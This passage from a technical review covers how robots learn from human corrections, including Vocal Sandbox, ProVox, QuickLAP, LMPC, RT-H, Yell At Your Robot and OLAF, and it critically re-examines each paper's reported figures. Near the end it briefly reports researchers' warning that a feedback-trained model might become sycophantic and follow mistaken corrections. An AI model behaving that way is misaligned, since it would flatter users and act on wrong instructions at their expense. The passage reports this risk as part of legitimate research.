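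Replacing old information also has drawbacks. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) considers a resident who falls ill and leaves a laptop on the bedroom desk instead of in a backpack. In the experiments, robots that had kept their history searched more successfully when the illness returned, mostly by reusing past sightings. The paper also cites earlier evidence that errors accumulate when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. Both findings are reasons to keep the original corrections alongside any summary of them.

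### Letting the user inspect what the robot learned

Sadigh's group took a more explicit approach in *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), a system that stores named objects and skills that the user teaches it. If it doesn't recognise "the toy car", the user clicks on the car in a camera image. If it has no skill for "packing" something, the user explains the task using existing skills: pick up the candy, move it above the bag, drop it. A language model turns the explanation into a function that also works for other objects. Users can teach new movements by guiding the arm by hand.

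A screen shows the robot's plan and the object or path it has identified, and the user has to approve both before the robot moves. If the robot is about to pack a ball instead of the candy, the user can see whether it misunderstood the request or misidentified the object. In Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024), Karamcheti calls this modular design "the key mechanism we have right now for trust and reliability".

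Eight people without expert knowledge packed gift bags with Vocal Sandbox and two reduced versions of it, over 23 hours in total. One reduced version could learn nothing new, and the other could learn combinations of skills but not new objects. With the full system, participants spent 22.1% less time supervising the robot, and its skills failed 67.1% less often. Together they taught it 17 new behaviours. The study supports teaching at both levels, but it did not include DROC, and nobody returned on another day to test whether the lessons were still useful. Grannen and colleagues expect the system to struggle with delicate work such as helping someone bathe, which requires more data than a few clicks or demonstrations provide.

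Its successor, *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025), lets users teach skills before the task starts and view, edit or delete them. This makes a wrong lesson simple to fix, provided the user recognises that it is wrong. In a study with 26 people, five taught a skill called "pack" but defined it in three different ways, so one person's lesson may not suit another.

Nine people also packed lunch bags with both systems. They took 11.63 minutes on average with ProVox and 18.98 with Vocal Sandbox. The ProVox figure leaves out about 5.6 minutes of preparation. Counting that time reduces its advantage to less than two minutes for a single session. ProVox also suggests what to do next, so the time saved doesn't come from stored skills alone.

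### Storing a preference as a number

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, store preferences as weights instead of text or code. Their system learns from a driver who steers and speaks in a simulated car. It scores a possible route by adding up features such as distance from cones and puddles, each multiplied by a weight $\theta_i$. After a correction, it updates each weight:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}.$$

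Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the driver's steering changed the feature, and $\mu_i$ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the driver's words. The number $\sigma_i^2$ is high when the language model's estimate is uncertain, and $\Lambda_i$ is high when the words are not about that feature.

As an invented example, suppose a driver says "stay away from the cones" while swerving away from a cone and towards a puddle, which changes the cone feature by 0.4 and the puddle feature by −0.4. From the steering alone, the system might change the two weights by those same amounts and wrongly infer that the driver likes puddles. The driver's words make the cone relevant, so with $\Lambda = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\mu = 1$, its weight rises by $(0.1 + 1)/1.25 = 0.88$. For the puddle, which the driver didn't mention, $\Lambda = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 9$ and $\mu = 0$, so its weight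 changes by only $-3.6/901$, about −0.004.

In simulations with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.076 with QuickLAP and 0.594 with steering alone. Words alone worked nearly as well as QuickLAP in the simulations, but in a study with 15 people, QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either words or steering alone. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any feature. The researchers had shown participants the driving behaviour to teach, so the study did not test whether people could teach their own preferences.

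A new correction can shift a weight back, so conflicting lessons don't accumulate as separate entries, as they might in DROC. But the driver can't find one bad correction in the weights and delete it. The weights can also represent only preferences about features the designers chose in advance, up to six in these experiments. They could make a car keep further from cones, but they can't represent a rule such as "open the drawer first".

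## Training the model on past corrections

A stored lesson helps only if the system retrieves it and the model applies it correctly. Fine-tuning lets past teaching affect every later task without retrieval. Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used fine-tuning to make a language model easier to teach. Their method, Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC), lets people correct the robot during the day and trains the model on those conversations overnight.

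### From a chat message to a movement

The person types in a chat window next to a simulation of the robot. PaLM 2-S, a language model from 2023, writes reward code, a short program that scores what the robot does. For "pick up the apple", the code might give a higher score the closer the hand is to the apple, then set a target 25 centimetres higher. A motion controller simulates possible movements and carries out the ones that score best. The person watches and types a correction, and the model rewrites the code. If the robot hasn't succeeded within seven rounds, the session counts as a failure.

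### Predicting the rest of the conversation

Liang and colleagues represent a session as a sequence,

$$[P, h_0, c_0, h_1, c_1, \ldots, h_T, c_T, r],$$

where $P$ describes the robot and its commands, each $h$ is a message from the person, each $c$ is the code that the model wrote in response, and $r$ marks success. They fine-tuned the model to take the start of a successful session and predict the rest, including what the person would type.

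LMPC is named after model predictive control, a robotics technique in which a controller predicts several possible futures, takes the first step of the best one and then predicts again. LMPC applies this to conversations. At each turn it samples eight continuations, picks the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, and returns only its first piece of code. If none succeeds within the length limit, it picks one at random.

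As an invented example with three continuations instead of eight, suppose someone types "put the apple in the bowl".

| First code | Imagined replies from the person | Turns to success |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to the apple | "Pick it up", then "put it in the bowl" | 3 |
| Carry the apple to the bowl | "Let go" | 2 |
| Push the apple towards the bowl | Corrections that continue up to the length limit | None |

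The system picks the second continuation and runs the code that carries the apple to the bowl. If the apple hits the rim, the person might type "lift it higher" instead of the predicted "let go". The system then discards its prediction and samples new continuations from the real conversation.

Because the model was trained only on successful sessions, it treats every continuation that reaches an end as successful and cannot estimate the risk that a response will fail. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on failed sessions so that it could predict failure, but that version's success rate on new tasks was 14 percentage points lower.

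A simpler variant, LMPC-Skip, learns to predict the final, correct code directly from the conversation so far. It doesn't predict the messages in between or compare continuations.

Both versions also use information about who was teaching. The researchers ranked users by their success, giving more credit for tasks that others found hard, and labeled the top quarter "top-user" in the training data. When anyone uses the finished model, the system applies that label, so the model responds as it would to a skilled teacher. In tests with two of the robots, the full method did 10.5 points worse on new tasks without the labels. It did 21.7 points worse when trained only on the top users' sessions, so the other users' data helped too. The top users tended to be kinder and to give fewer exact numbers, though Liang and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

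### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Thirty-five people who were not researchers or engineers taught 78 tasks to five types of simulated robot, including a robot dog and a pair of arms. The researchers held out 27 tasks for testing and fine-tuned the models on 299 successful sessions from the other tasks, along with reworded copies of the messages. In the comparison, the system assigned each session a model at random, and users didn't know which one they had.

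The researchers also tested retrieval without fine-tuning, an approach modelled on DROC. They added five relevant examples to the model's input, each pairing an earlier instruction with the code that finally worked. The table gives the results on the held-out tasks.

| Model | Success | Success on first turn | Success after feedback | Average chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
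| Retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| Full LMPC | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 26.9% is a gain in percentage points, as success rose from 39.4% to 66.3%. The relative increase is about two thirds.

The average turn counts, 2.4 before fine-tuning and 1.9 after it, include the original instruction, although the abstract describes the change as a drop in corrections. Successful sessions therefore needed about 1.4 corrections before fine-tuning and 0.9 after it. The averages leave out failures, so a model can appear quick to teach if it fails on the tasks that need the most corrections.

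LMPC-Skip does best on the first turn because it is trained to produce the finished code immediately. The full method also learns how people react to imperfect attempts, which is more useful once the first attempt has failed. Of the sessions still unsolved after one turn, the full method solved 48%, compared with 31% for LMPC-Skip and 27% for the original model. This comparison is a little unfair to LMPC-Skip, which had already solved more sessions and may have been left with harder ones. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first response and the full method afterwards, but report no test of the combination.

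Retrieval raised the overall success rate, but the share of held-out tasks that anyone managed to teach fell from 81.5% to 75.0%. With either fine-tuned model, that share rose to 88.9%. This suggests that retrieved examples help mainly with tasks that resemble them. The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning beats DROC, because the method tested here retrieved finished code instead of distilled lessons. That makes it closer to the saved plans that DROC outperformed in Zha and colleagues' tests.

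Fine-tuning also helped with unfamiliar robots. When the researchers trained the full method on three types of robot and tested it on the other two, its success rate was 31.5 points higher than the original model's. The new robots used different commands, so the model couldn't simply reuse old code.

The evidence from real robots is weaker. Average success over eight tasks rose from 53.8% to 75%. The paper describes the improvement as "across all tasks", but success rates did not change on five of the eight. With four or five trials per task, the gain was seven extra successes in 35 trials, six of them in teaching the robot dog to hop and to trot. The average number of turns stayed at 2.9. Some failures had little to do with language. The mobile robot knocked over a can in every simulated trial but in only one of five real ones, because its arm moved too slowly.

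The researchers then fine-tuned again, adding people's sessions with the improved models. After this second round, success on held-out tasks fell by 1.9 points for the full method and 4.7 points for LMPC-Skip. Training on past sessions therefore helped once, but the paper gives no evidence that repeating it keeps improving the robot.

### Correcting a phrase before the robot acts on it

In LMPC, the person corrects a program after seeing what it does. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, describe a robot that people can correct during a movement. They started from the design of RT-2, an earlier VLA policy, and split each decision into two steps. From the camera image $o$ and the task $g$, the model predicts a language motion $z$, such as "move arm forward". It then uses all three to predict the movement $a$:

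$$\pi(a, z \mid o, g) = \pi_h(z \mid o, g)\,\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z).$$

The second step also uses the image, so how far the arm moves for a given phrase depends on the scene. Given "move arm left", the robot can bring an oatmeal packet over a bowl or line up a lid with a jar.

A program wrote these phrases from the recorded movements. For each movement, it ignored the smallest components and named the others in order of size. If the arm was mostly moving forward while the gripper began to close, the label was "move arm forward and close gripper". The program produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

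Suppose the robot starts to close its gripper before it reaches a can. The person presses a key and types "move arm forward". This phrase replaces the model's phrase, and the second step turns it into a movement. The system saves the image, the task and the new phrase, and later training uses this example to update only the first step. The model can already move the arm forward and needs to learn when to do so, which is a much smaller change than learning a new movement.

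Both steps share the same weights, so changing one could damage the other. Belkhale and colleagues therefore mixed the corrections with the original demonstrations, which outnumbered them by about 300 to 1, and showed the model each correction about 50 times as often as a demonstration.

They tested the method on eight kitchen tasks, including opening a pistachio jar and pulling a napkin from a dispenser, with ten trials per task. For training, they collected 30 successful episodes with corrections for each task. For comparison, they trained RT-2 on the same number of episodes in which a person had taken over the arm remotely.

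| Policy | Before training on corrections | After |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected with phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-2, corrected by remote control | 25% | 13% |

Belkhale and colleagues report a 50-point advantage for RT-H, but 15 points of that existed before any corrections. They say themselves that it is fairer to compare how much each model changed. RT-H gained 23 points, while RT-2 lost 12. They suspect RT-2 got worse because the remotely controlled movements were too different from those it had trained on. With phrase corrections, the model still produces the movements. When they trained RT-H on those movements as well as the phrases, it gained only 9 points, which supports their decision to retrain only the first step.

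RT-H succeeded almost every time when a person could correct it live, so its main problem was choosing the right phrase. But training on corrections made it worse at one task. The robot would grip an oatmeal packet and then keep predicting "close gripper", perhaps because that correction was too common in the data. A designer can at least read the phrase and see what went wrong. Phrases are less helpful when the error is in the second step, turning the phrase into movement. If the arm overshoots after "move arm left", the person has to keep sending it back, which can be slower than remote control.

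More recent work supports training on detailed language mixed with ordinary instructions. *FineVLA* (2026) used human-checked descriptions of details such as which arm to use and where to touch an object. Its policies did best when trained on one to two ordinary instructions for every detailed one.

### Corrections in freer wording

RT-H's phrases describe simple movements of the arm, gripper and base. *Yell At Your Robot* accepts more varied corrections, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". Its high-level policy chooses an instruction every four seconds, and a separate low-level policy turns it into movements of two arms. When the user says "stop" and gives a correction, the words go straight to the low-level policy. The system saves the correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the user's reaction time. It later fine-tunes only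 the high-level policy on this data.

The researchers tested the system on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials per condition. Live corrections raised the success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and stage. After fine-tuning, the robot worked without live corrections and its success rate still rose by 15 to 45 points. The high-level policy also began to correct mistakes by itself, for example by choosing "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, so the results are more relevant to ordinary users.

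Unlike LMPC, this system kept improving over several rounds of training on the bag task. The amount of data may explain the difference. The researchers collected 2,028 corrections for that one task, while LMPC's 299 original sessions covered dozens of tasks.

The low-level policy still limits what a correction can achieve, and the robot often failed even with a person guiding it. The robot can follow "rotate the gripper clockwise" only if its training covered something similar. For the bag task alone, the researchers first recorded 1,170 narrated demonstrations. Chen and colleagues cite this need for custom data as a drawback.

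*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that retrains the policy controlling the robot's movements. The user stops the robot and types a correction such as "to pick up the tomato sauce, you should move to your left". GPT-4 receives the positions of the robot and the object as numbers, along with a list of simple moves, and chooses the move that best fits the correction. OLAF adds this move to the robot's recorded actions from just before the stop, when the mistake probably happened, and then trains the policy on the altered recording.

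On four simulated tasks, the policy averaged 46% success when trained on the unaltered recordings and 64% when trained with detailed corrections. Success averaged 55% when GPT-4 chose moves without seeing the person's words, so about half the gain came from GPT-4's own reasoning about the task, helped by exact coordinates from the simulator and by the person's choice of when to stop the robot. The rest came from the wording of the corrections, all supplied by one computer science student.

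Liu and colleagues' results also complicate RT-H's comparison with remote control. When a person took over the simulated arm and the policy trained on those movements, average success was 81% without verbal corrections and 86% with them. Their policy was far smaller than RT-H's and had 100 new recordings per task instead of 30. Learning from remote control can work well, so the drop in RT-2's performance is probably specific to that model and training set.

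### Training models to use feedback

All these systems need people to spend hours correcting robots. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) train a language model to use feedback, with no person or robot involved in the training. One copy of the model, the student, attempts a maths problem. Another copy, the teacher, can see the solution and gives hints without revealing it. The student earns a reward only if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns, so training favours responses that make good use of the hints.

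The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on maths alone and then tested it with a teacher on visual puzzles, programming and linguistic problems. Average success rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while ordinary training on single answers brought no improvement. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word after a detailed hint. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with LMPC, where the most common failure that they identified in their fine-tuned models was code that didn't respond to the user's feedback.

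Both methods also predict the other side of the conversation. LMPC predicts the user's messages to choose its next response. Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict the teacher's criticism, then had it criticise its own answers. It did better with its own criticism than with criticism from a teacher who knew the solution.

It is uncertain how well this would carry over to robots. A program can check a maths answer, but often only the user can judge whether a robot has put the cups in the right place. Klissarov and colleagues also warn that a model trained to accept feedback might become sycophantic, which in a robot could mean following a mistaken correction. The model still doesn't retain what it learns from a conversation after the conversation ends.

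In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model coaches a robot's policy in words, and the system fine-tunes the policy on the successful runs so that it can later work without the coach. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the coach, since the untrained model that Kwon and colleagues asked for corrections could not fix any failures.

A coach also can't know what a particular user prefers, so *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses people's corrections to change which features of a task the robot considers. A correction can add a missing feature, broaden an overly specific one or remove an irrelevant one. The robot then learns from demonstrations using the edited set of features.
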